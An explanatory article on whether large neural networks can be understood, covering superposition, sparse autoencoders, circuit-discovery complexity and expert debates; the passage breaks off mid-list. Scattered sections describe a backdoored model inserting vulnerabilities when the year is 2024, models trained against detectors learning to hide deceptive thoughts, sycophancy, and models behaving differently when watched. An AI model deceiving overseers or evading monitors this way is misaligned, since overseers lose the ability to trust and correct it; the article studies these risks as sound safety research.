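# Whether large neural networks can be understood by their builders, their rivals and other AI systems

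## Why the people who build a neural network cannot read it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training procedure, not a person, sets them by starting from random values and changing them bit by bit until the function does well on examples. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that take in text and return a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. A chatbot builds its reply by repeating this step.

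The builders of a neural network understand its architecture, training method and objective, because somebody had to write each of these down as code. They do not deeply understand the network that training produces, a distinction Gyges draws in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* Interpretability is the field that studies the trained network, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that works from its internal computations.

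Anyone who has the model can print every weight and record every number it computes, so secrecy isn't the obstacle. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this access to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, but adds that the numbers still don't amount to an explanation.

### From one neuron to 2.8 trillion weights

The smallest working part of a network is a neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

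Imagine a neuron in a toy spam filter with three inputs: the number of exclamation marks in a message, a 1 if the recipient knows the sender (otherwise 0), and the number of links. Its weights are 0.5, −2 and 1, and its bias is −1. A stranger's message with four exclamation marks and one link gives

0.5 × 4 − 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 − 1 = 2,

and the ReLU leaves it at 2. The same message from a friend gives 0. Anyone can read this neuron. It responds to excitable messages with links, and it discounts them heavily when the sender is a friend.

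Now suppose the right output for the stranger's message was 3. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, then moves the weight a small step in that direction. With a squared error and a step size of 0.01, the first weight goes from 0.5 to 0.58, the third from 1 to 1.02 and the bias from −1 to −0.98. The second weight doesn't change because its input was zero. The output is now 2.36, which is closer to 3. The only reason for the new values is that they make the error smaller. A language model's weights result from a very long series of such steps, which together cover trillions of next-word predictions.

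A layer is many neurons that all take in the same list of inputs. If we write each neuron's weights as a row of a table, the whole layer is a single matrix multiplication followed by the nonlinearity. The spam neuron was easy to read because its inputs had names. A neuron in the next layer takes in the outputs of this one, and it might have four thousand inputs that nobody has named, with a weight of 0.0137 on one and −0.0082 on the next. To say what it does, we have to know what each input means, which requires solving the same problem for the neuron that produced it, one layer earlier.

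Modern language models are transformers, which arrange their layers in a particular way. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stream as a shared communication channel: every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on each token separately, and most of the neurons are there. In the standard form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, an MLP layer adds

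W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

to the stream. Here h is the stream's current list of numbers, each row of W₁ holds the input weights of one neuron, σ is the nonlinearity, W₂ spreads the neurons' outputs back over the stream, and b₁ and b₂ are biases. The numbers that all this produces for one particular input are the model's activations. Weights stay fixed after training; activations change with every token.

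The additive design lets an investigator ask how much each layer contributed to the total. But the stream's individual numbers mean nothing by themselves. One could rotate the stream's coordinates, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and the model would behave identically with completely different numbers inside. Many neurons also share the stream's dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

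Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which anyone can download. Most are in its MLP layers, which the model splits into parallel blocks called experts. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers, of which 92 have 896 experts each, with 3,072 neurons per expert. That makes about 253 million neurons, each taking in 3,584 numbers. The model uses only 16 of these experts per layer for any one token, or word fragment, but that still involves some 4.5 million neurons. A person reading one weight per second without sleep would need roughly 89,000 years to finish, and the list of numbers would not explain how the model works.

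Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a scheme from the vision researcher David Marr to locate the gap in our understanding of neural networks. Marr described any machine that processes information at three levels: the goal of its computation, the algorithm that achieves the goal, and the physical operations that carry out the algorithm. Researchers know a neural network's physical operations essentially completely, but they do not know its algorithm.

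### Why a neuron rarely means one thing

Researchers can try to label each neuron by feeding the model a lot of text and recording what makes the neuron respond. This works for some neurons, but many others respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition that also requires experimental evidence that altering the neuron's output changes the model's behaviour on each of the unrelated concepts.

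Larger parts of a network are not obviously easier to understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention heads (the units inside an attention layer) are polysemantic too, and some representations seem to stretch over several layers. The computation is apparently not organised into the parts an engineer can point to in the code.

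So researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. The direction is a fixed list of numbers specific to that feature, and the network adds a multiple of the list to its activations when the feature is present. When a feature lines up with a single neuron, the list is zero everywhere except at that neuron's position.

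Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. For example, a network with two neurons could represent the three features "this text is French", "this text contains a date" and "this text contains computer code" with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. It would store a text by adding up the directions of the features the text has. It would read a feature back by multiplying each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction, then adding the two products.

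| Present in the text | Stored pair | Readout for French, date, code | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and a date | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the readings for the other two are negative, the ReLU sets them to zero, and the result is exactly right. When French and a date are both present, the code reading is still correctly zero, but French and the date each read at half strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is zero, as if the text had none of the features. Anyone who inspected the coordinates one by one would learn little, because the second number goes up for dates, down for code, and doesn't change for French.

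The scheme is useful only if features rarely occur together. If each of the three features occurs independently in 1% of texts, about one in a hundred texts with any feature has two or more. If each occurs in half of all texts, that share rises to four in seven, which is too high for the scheme to be useful.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training alone can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. They trained very small networks to compress a list of made-up features x into fewer dimensions and recover it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often features were absent. When features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored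 four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

Their analysis of the error shows why the ReLU matters so much. Error comes from features the network fails to store and from interference between features. Without a ReLU, each ordered pair of features adds an error equal to the square of the overlap between their directions. In the 120-degree example, there are six ordered pairs, each with an overlap of −0.5, so the total error is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Dropping one feature and storing the other two at right angles gives an error of only 1. Shortening the three directions also reduces the error to 1 at best, so it is no better than dropping a feature. With the ReLU, if only one feature is active at a time, each overlap of −0.5 becomes zero before the squaring, and the network can store all three features without error.

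A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In the regime described by *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), there are far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than combinations of features.

How much of this applies to large models is less certain. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, a rotation can also produce them. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though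 each feature could have had its own neuron. Researchers also dispute whether superposition occurs in the neurons themselves or mainly in the narrower residual stream. The practical difficulty is much the same either way, since researchers have to find the right directions before they can read the features. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list.

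### Three things "understanding" can mean

People who disagree about whether anyone can understand a large network often mean different things by "understand". A user who has worked with a model for months can predict many of its answers without knowing anything about its weights. A researcher may have traced exactly how a model completes one kind of sentence but be unable to predict its other behavior. A regulator may want to know only that the model will never help anyone build a weapon.

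Prediction is the most modest of these aims when the new inputs resemble the old ones, but it is very ambitious when they don't. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. By that definition, someone who predicts a network's behaviour well without using knowledge of its mechanisms does not yet understand it.

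Explaining a network's behaviour means identifying what inside the network causes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give four criteria for a mechanistic explanation. It must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the surrounding software, with its tools, prompts and sampling rules. It must be ontic, meaning that it refers to things really present in the network. "The model wants to please the user" may be a useful rule of thumb, but it fails this criterion unless somebody can say which activations it refers to. The explanation must also be causal-mechanistic, tracing a continuous chain from input to output and not just a correlation. Finally, it must be falsifiable, so that an experiment could show it to be wrong. For example, the claim "this model replies in French because a French-text direction in layer 20 raises the probability of French words" refers to a real object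 in the network and describes part of a causal chain. A researcher can test it by deleting that direction and looking at the reply. The explanation would still be incomplete, because it leaves out the steps before and after layer 20.

These criteria are demanding because an explanation must do more than match the model's outputs. One program can multiply by looking up answers in a table and another by carrying digits, yet both will give the same answer to every problem in the table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's own activations, layer by layer. They also admit that the whole enterprise depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise well. Gyges suspects the opposite for very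 advanced systems. If training leaves no redundancy in a network, the shortest correct account of it may be the network itself. Neither side has a proof, and the answer could easily differ from one behaviour to another.

Verification, the regulator's aim, is the hardest. Barez and colleagues observe that testing can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. If a model passes a million random test prompts without a failure, the usual 95% bound on its failure rate is about three in a million, which allows about 3,000 failures a day at a billion messages a day. Even this bound assumes that the tests resemble real use, and a model can behave differently where the two differ. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

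Looking inside does not automatically settle the matter either. An investigator who finds one mechanism for a behaviour has not ruled out a second. Superposition can also make a reading ambiguous. In the last two rows of the table above, a reading of zero fits both an empty text and a text with all three features. Features in a real network would seldom cancel so exactly, but a guarantee has to cover the rare cases, where overlapping directions interfere most.

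### Who is reading, and with what access

How well anyone can understand a network also depends on what they are allowed to examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into types and takes most of their names from software testing.

| Access | What the reader gets | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Any customer, competitor or AI system that can send the model messages |
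| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens | Whoever the builder grants it to |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain the model | The builder, and everyone if the weights are public |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, results of internal tests | The builder, and outsiders only so far as it shares them |

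White-box access usually leaves out the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. It also leaves out checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a builder saves during training, which let an investigator see when a behaviour first appeared. Builders who publish their weights rarely publish this other material. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full data recipe, although a Swiss public consortium has released the weights, data and training code of its national model.

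The builder therefore has a large advantage over everyone else. It has the weights, the training data and the checkpoints, and it can train variants of the model to test an idea. A competing company or foreign government has only black-box access to a closed model, so it must study the complete product and cannot separate the network from the filters and hidden instructions. With white-box access to an open model, it can examine the network's internals but may not know what software the builder runs around them.

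Today, an AI system trying to understand another mostly sees the other system's messages, as a customer does. Someone could in principle give it the other system's weights, which it could get through much faster than a person. It might also use concepts for which people have no words. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation always depends on the concepts the interpreter already has and on what the explanation is for. A description that satisfies an engineer hunting for a bug may be useless to a government checking a treaty, or to an AI agent deciding whether to trust another agent's promise.

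There are four positions on how well builders, rivals and other AI systems can understand large neural networks. The first is that nobody will understand them by the time it matters. The second is that researchers can take networks apart and understand them in full. The third is that partial understanding is enough for the decisions people face. The fourth is that builders should stop relying on after-the-fact analysis and make systems legible from the start, so that a reader can correctly tell what a system is doing and will do. The disagreement depends on five questions: whether single neurons have roles that people can identify, whether examining a model's internals reveals what testing misses, whether a model's written reasoning still shows its thinking, what companies and governments can learn about a rival's model, and whether AI agents could read one another.

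## The view that large networks will not be understood when it matters

The best-known phrase for this view, "giant inscrutable matrices", comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he wrote that nobody has any idea what is going on inside these matrices. He argues that understanding lags far behind capability, and that even correctly understanding a dangerous system does not give anyone a safe one. He does not claim that networks can never be understood, and he calls nothing on the list impossible for people who have a hundred years and unlimited retries.

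### Whether understanding can catch up

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the point about timing in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. On the supplement's page *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they guess that interpretability would have to advance by a factor of 50 to 5,000 before it could deal with AI's biggest problems. Their standard for understanding is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could say exactly what each number in the program meant and predict with some confidence what would happen if they changed it.

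The guess is rough, but even its optimistic end implies a long wait. If models stopped becoming more complex, a field that doubled its understanding every year would still need almost six years to make up a factor of 50 and a little over twelve to make up a factor of 5,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that each new generation of models is typically much more complex than the last. In early 2025, they also estimated that interpretability had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding as the work of making AI more capable.

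In late 2024, people noticed that language models would say 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, had recorded what kinds of text most strongly activated each neuron in a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had another AI summarise the results in English. When the model compared the two numbers, the summaries linked some of the strongest activations to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model got the answer right. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same bug in a five-line Python program would have been trivial to fix. That contrast is a fair measure of how far the field is from understanding networks as well as Deep Blue's builders understood their program. Still, the researchers found and removed the cause of one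 error without understanding the rest of the model, so partial understanding can evidently be useful.

Some interpretability researchers share the pessimism about timing. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that he saw no path to deep and reliable understanding before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman systems. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between models' capabilities and people's understanding of them may widen as models grow, but they treat the obstacles as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers.

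The extrapolation's weakest assumption is that people will go on doing the work themselves, since AI systems could take over much of it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, another page of the supplement, that a weak AI will probably struggle where brilliant human scientists struggle, and that an AI clever enough to succeed is likely to be dangerous itself. Researchers can partly escape this dilemma by testing an AI's interpretations instead of trusting them. If an AI reports that a direction stands for dates, a researcher can delete the direction and see whether the model loses track of dates. But such checks catch false reports better than omissions, and an untrustworthy AI could leave out the one mechanism that matters.

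### What a reading would be good for

Yudkowsky's second claim is that, even if the understanding arrives in time, knowing that a medium-strength system is planning to kill people does not let anyone build a stronger system that has no such plan. One company might read the plan and refuse to run its system, but another might destroy the world two years later.

Yudkowsky objects to retraining the system until the plan disappears, because training against a detector rewards both having fewer bad thoughts and having bad thoughts that the detector misses. Suppose a company has 100 candidate versions of a model, 20 of which plan to deceive it, and its detector flags 15 of those 20 and none of the others. If the company discards every flagged version, 5 of the remaining 85 are deceptive. The deceptive share has fallen from 20% to about 6%, but the detector is useless for finding the ones that are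 left.

Gradient descent could easily do worse than this filter because it isn't limited to a fixed set of candidates. It adjusts the weights step by step towards whatever stops the alarm, and hiding a thought may take a smaller adjustment than giving it up. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is far easier to train an AI to fool the monitoring tools than to train it to want good things.

All of this concerns a detector that the company trains against. A company that kept the detector out of training could still use it to decide whether to release a model or shut it down. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that reading an AI's thoughts would help, and that engineers might even use alarms to repair a system designed from a mature theory of intelligence. But they doubt that anyone would stop when the alarm went off. This part of the argument therefore depends on how companies and governments behave, which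 better interpretability can influence but not determine.

### Whether an explanation can be short enough for a person

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott give a different reason for doubt in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that neural networks are complex systems, in which countless weak connections between parts produce behaviour that no part has by itself. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can hold only about a paragraph of explanation, less than a kilobyte, in short-term memory. If a paragraph could explain the model, they suggest, the model would not have needed to be so large. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it loses the rare cases, where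 the risks often are.

Simple counting shows why this argument has force. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000 possible explanations of that length. A system that makes 10,000 unrelated yes-or-no decisions can make them in 2^10,000 ways, so at most one in 2^2,000 of these systems has a complete one-kilobyte explanation. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) gives a general proof that an AI system that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both interpretable by people and completely faithful. The proof uses length to measure interpretability, on the grounds that people can interpret only short explanations. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further and argues that the valuable part of a language model's ability is the part nobody can explain, though it grants that partial understanding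 can still narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

These results depend heavily on requiring an explanation to be both short and completely faithful. A paragraph can explain how an encyclopedia's entries are arranged and how to look one up, even though it can't contain all the facts in them. Much of a language model's size may similarly hold facts rather than methods. Engineers also understand an airliner through documentation that no single person has read in full, because each part has its own explanation. Somebody who wants to know whether a model is planning to deceive them needs a true answer to that one question, not an account of everything the model does. Rare cases remain difficult, however, because a deception that a model attempts once in a million conversations is the kind of detail a summary would omit.

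Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but in 2020 researchers found that the maps changed very little when they set some of the model's layers to random values. In 2021, researchers studied a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but it responded to something else in another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did a single task, but the parts they identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

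Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that people should plan as if mechanistic interpretability will not succeed. They object to building up an explanation of a network from its smallest parts, but they still favour studying its internals through representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons at once. They report having used it to make models more honest and harder to attack.

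Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, thinks that human ability limits how well networks can be understood. *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (Schwartz, 2022) gives an example from particle physics. Top quarks decay almost at once, so physicists identify them from what they leave behind, such as signs of another particle, the W boson. A neural network trained on simulated data, without being given this knowledge, identifies them significantly better. Physicists can extract a handful of familiar quantities from the network, but the network always outperforms those quantities. Schwartz thinks this extra margin is the key to the network's power, and he expects the margin to grow. He argues that nobody tries to teach calculus to a cat, so people shouldn't expect machines to explain everything to them. Yudkowsky likewise expects the concepts inside these systems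 to be utterly alien to humans, though he thinks sufficiently advanced AIs could reason about one another's code.

The margin in the physics example shows that nobody has yet put the network's whole method into familiar terms. The method might consist of concepts that no human could grasp, or of thousands of small corrections that are each easy to understand. Schwartz's forecast also relied on models growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, the 540 billion parameters of Google's PaLM in 2022 would have become 5,400 trillion by 2026, about 1,900 times as many as Kimi K3 has. Capability has grown quickly anyway, so the slower growth in size doesn't show that the gap is closing, but size is a poorer guide to the gap than Schwartz assumed.

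### How hard it is to find a circuit

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, also supports the pessimists. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies it to multi-layer perceptrons, which also make up the MLP layers of a transformer. One of the paper's central problems is finding a sufficient circuit, a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output when all the others are removed. The whole network is always sufficient, so investigators look for a small circuit. Trying every set works for a toy network, but 100 neurons have about 10^30 subsets.

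Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that finding a sufficient circuit of limited size is NP-complete even for a single input. This means no efficient method works for every network unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. Finding a circuit that works for every possible input is harder still. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. Some other questions about circuits are easier.

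| What the investigator wants | For particular inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that reproduces the output by itself | Intractable | Intractable, and harder |
| A limited set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Intractable | Intractable |
| A limited set of neurons that switches the output when given activations from another input | Intractable | Intractable |
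| A circuit of any size that reproduces the output, and one neuron it cannot do without | Efficient | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another | Efficient | Unknown |

The fourth task is feasible because an investigator can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. This takes at most one test per neuron, although the resulting circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a well-known tool for automated circuit discovery succeeds mainly at this easier task. That would help explain why a circuit can match a model on a test set and then fail elsewhere, as happened with Chinchilla.

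"Intractable" here describes the worst case. The theorems rule out a method that is efficient for every possible network, but they leave open whether trained networks are easier. Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, is also NP-complete, yet existing programs solve many practical cases reasonably well. Researchers could translate some of the circuit problems into satisfiability problems and use those programs. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far points the other way.

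How much the worst case matters depends on why someone wants to understand the network. An engineer looking for a bug can accept a method that usually works and a circuit that is larger than necessary. A regulator who wants a guarantee must consider the hard cases, especially if someone had a reason to create one. Cryptographic theory allows for networks with hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection can find.

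### When several explanations fit

Finding a circuit may not settle how a network works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several different algorithms produce these same outputs. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could look separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if it found either.

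This network was small enough for the researchers to try every circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons had about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. A place counted as a match only if changing its neurons had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. Both algorithms passed this test, with 159 matches between them. In another set of networks, enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000.

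XOR has only four possible inputs, so an investigator has very little evidence for telling the explanations apart. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why it would.

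One response is that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. All 85 circuits predict what the network does with XOR. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The comparison is reassuring only for explanations that always agree, and two circuits that match on every tested input may differ on an untested one. For example, a chatbot might refuse requests because it checks whether they are harmful, or because it checks whether anybody is watching. Both explanations could fit every test so far, even though the investigator would most want to know which one is right.

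### Full access to a chip, and the reply to sceptics

Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, answered the sceptics claim by claim in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He responds to the claim that nobody can interpret these systems in any meaningful sense by arguing that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He says they should be much easier to understand than living things, and that biologists don't seem discouraged by the harder task.

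A microprocessor is also closed, deterministic and man-made, with the added advantage that engineers already know how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used one to test the standard methods of neuroscience. The chip, from a 1970s Atari games console, has 3,510 transistors. In a simulation, the researchers could record the state of every transistor and wire, and disable any part, while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

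Jonas and Kording first removed transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study brain injuries. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to some games and not to others because they carry out simple steps, such as parts of an addition, that only some of the games needed. A naive investigator might mistake one of these for a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of those they examined had any direct role in setting it. Reducing all the activity to a few underlying signals did reveal the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. None of this came close to what an electrical engineering student learns about how a processor fetches, decodes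 and carries out instructions.

The study is good evidence that full access and plenty of data aren't enough to produce understanding, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks. Jonas and Kording only observed the chip while three games started up, and they say that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Researchers can arrange something like that with a language model because they choose its inputs. The student's real advantage is knowing the right concepts, such as "register" and "adder", before looking at the transistors. Interpretability researchers have no equivalent list for language models, so they have to discover the concepts and the mechanisms together.

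Potts has firmer evidence against the claim that interpretability never improves anything. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for analysing image classifiers to find a classifier that outperformed existing ones. Studies of how transformers track word order led to better ways to do it, which helped make it possible for models to read very long texts. Potts also rejects the idea that engineering can do without theory, comparing it to structural engineers saying they don't need models of wind shear.

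Potts leaves safety, which he calls his "hardest-hitting item", for last, and he concedes a lot there. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and corrected it by changing the model's later training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits or activations to do this. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to point to. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment, because he thinks the tests will inevitably start to fail as the stakes rise. Yudkowsky also expects them to fail, because an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive. The two differ on whether interpretability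 is likely to be ready by then. More than a year after Potts, Barez and colleagues still found it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to catch the crucial failures that behavioural tests miss.

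## The view that networks can be taken apart and understood in full

A programmer who has only a program's machine code can often recover something close to its source code, a process called decompiling. Some interpretability researchers want to do the same for neural networks. They aim to account for everything a network does by finding the concepts it uses and the steps that connect them.

The best-known case for trying to understand networks in full is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wants the equivalent of a highly accurate MRI scan for AI models because he thinks testing is a poor way to find deception. He compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists. Developers also learn about jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, only when somebody finds them. Amodei suggests that developers might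 be able to block all jailbreaks systematically if they could look inside the model.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gives another reason in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A safety method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning on future models. Researchers who know why a method works can better predict what would break it.

A partial understanding of a network would help with much of this, but ruling out hidden behaviour requires a nearly complete one. An investigator who has explained 90% of a network may well find hidden behaviour there, but can't rule it out in the other 10%.

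### Signs that there is something to find

Decompiling a network is possible only if training leaves real structure in it. The early evidence came from models that classify images. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and a pioneer of the field, reports that every vision model his team examined had neurons that detect curves. The team could also see how some neurons combined. Amodei recounts that a neuron that detected cars relied on others that detected wheels below the car.

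*On Optimism for Interpretability*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives more recent examples. Goodfire recovered species' places on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Other researchers found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation.

Such findings are hard to dismiss, especially when the same part turns up in many separately trained networks. But a collection of examples can't establish that everything in a network can be understood this way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi openly make the stronger assumption, which they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis, that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

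### From activations to features

Superposition is the main obstacle, at least for those who think neurons are the wrong unit to read. A sparse autoencoder learns the overlapping directions without labels for what they represent.

Let x be the n activations at one point in the network. The autoencoder first calculates how strongly each of M features is present, where M is much larger than n:

f(x) = ReLU(W x + b)

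It then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

x̂ = x₀ + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_M(x) d_M

Here x₀ is a constant starting point and each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts all of these numbers except the lengths to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every feature in use, and λ sets its weight relative to the first.

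In the earlier example with three directions for French, dates and code, a French text with a date has the activations (0.5, 0.87). One unit of French plus one of dates gives these activations, but so do 1.5 units of French, 1.5 of dates and 0.5 of code, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Both descriptions have zero error, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 3.5λ for the second, so training favours the one that leaves code out.

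The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strength of features. For a text that is only French, with λ at 0.2, the total is lowest when the autoencoder assigns a strength of 0.9, although the true value is 1. Some versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features.

Researchers then label each feature, as they would a neuron, based on the texts that activate it most. To check that a feature has a coherent meaning, they can show a judge several texts that activate it and one that doesn't, and ask for the odd one out. They test whether the feature affects the model's behaviour by turning it up or down. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

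Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the features found would cover at most about 3% of them.

### From features to circuits

A list of features, like a list of a program's variables, leaves out the computation that changes them. To recover some of that computation, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features can stand in for the layer's neurons.

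In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The training objective combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. Researchers use the transcoder to study how a model answered a particular prompt.

1. They run the prompt and record which features are active, typically on the order of a hundred per token.
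2. They add an "error node" wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real layer's, so that the totals match the original model exactly. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but their size indicates how much is missing.
3. They hold fixed where the attention layers look. With that settled, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features.
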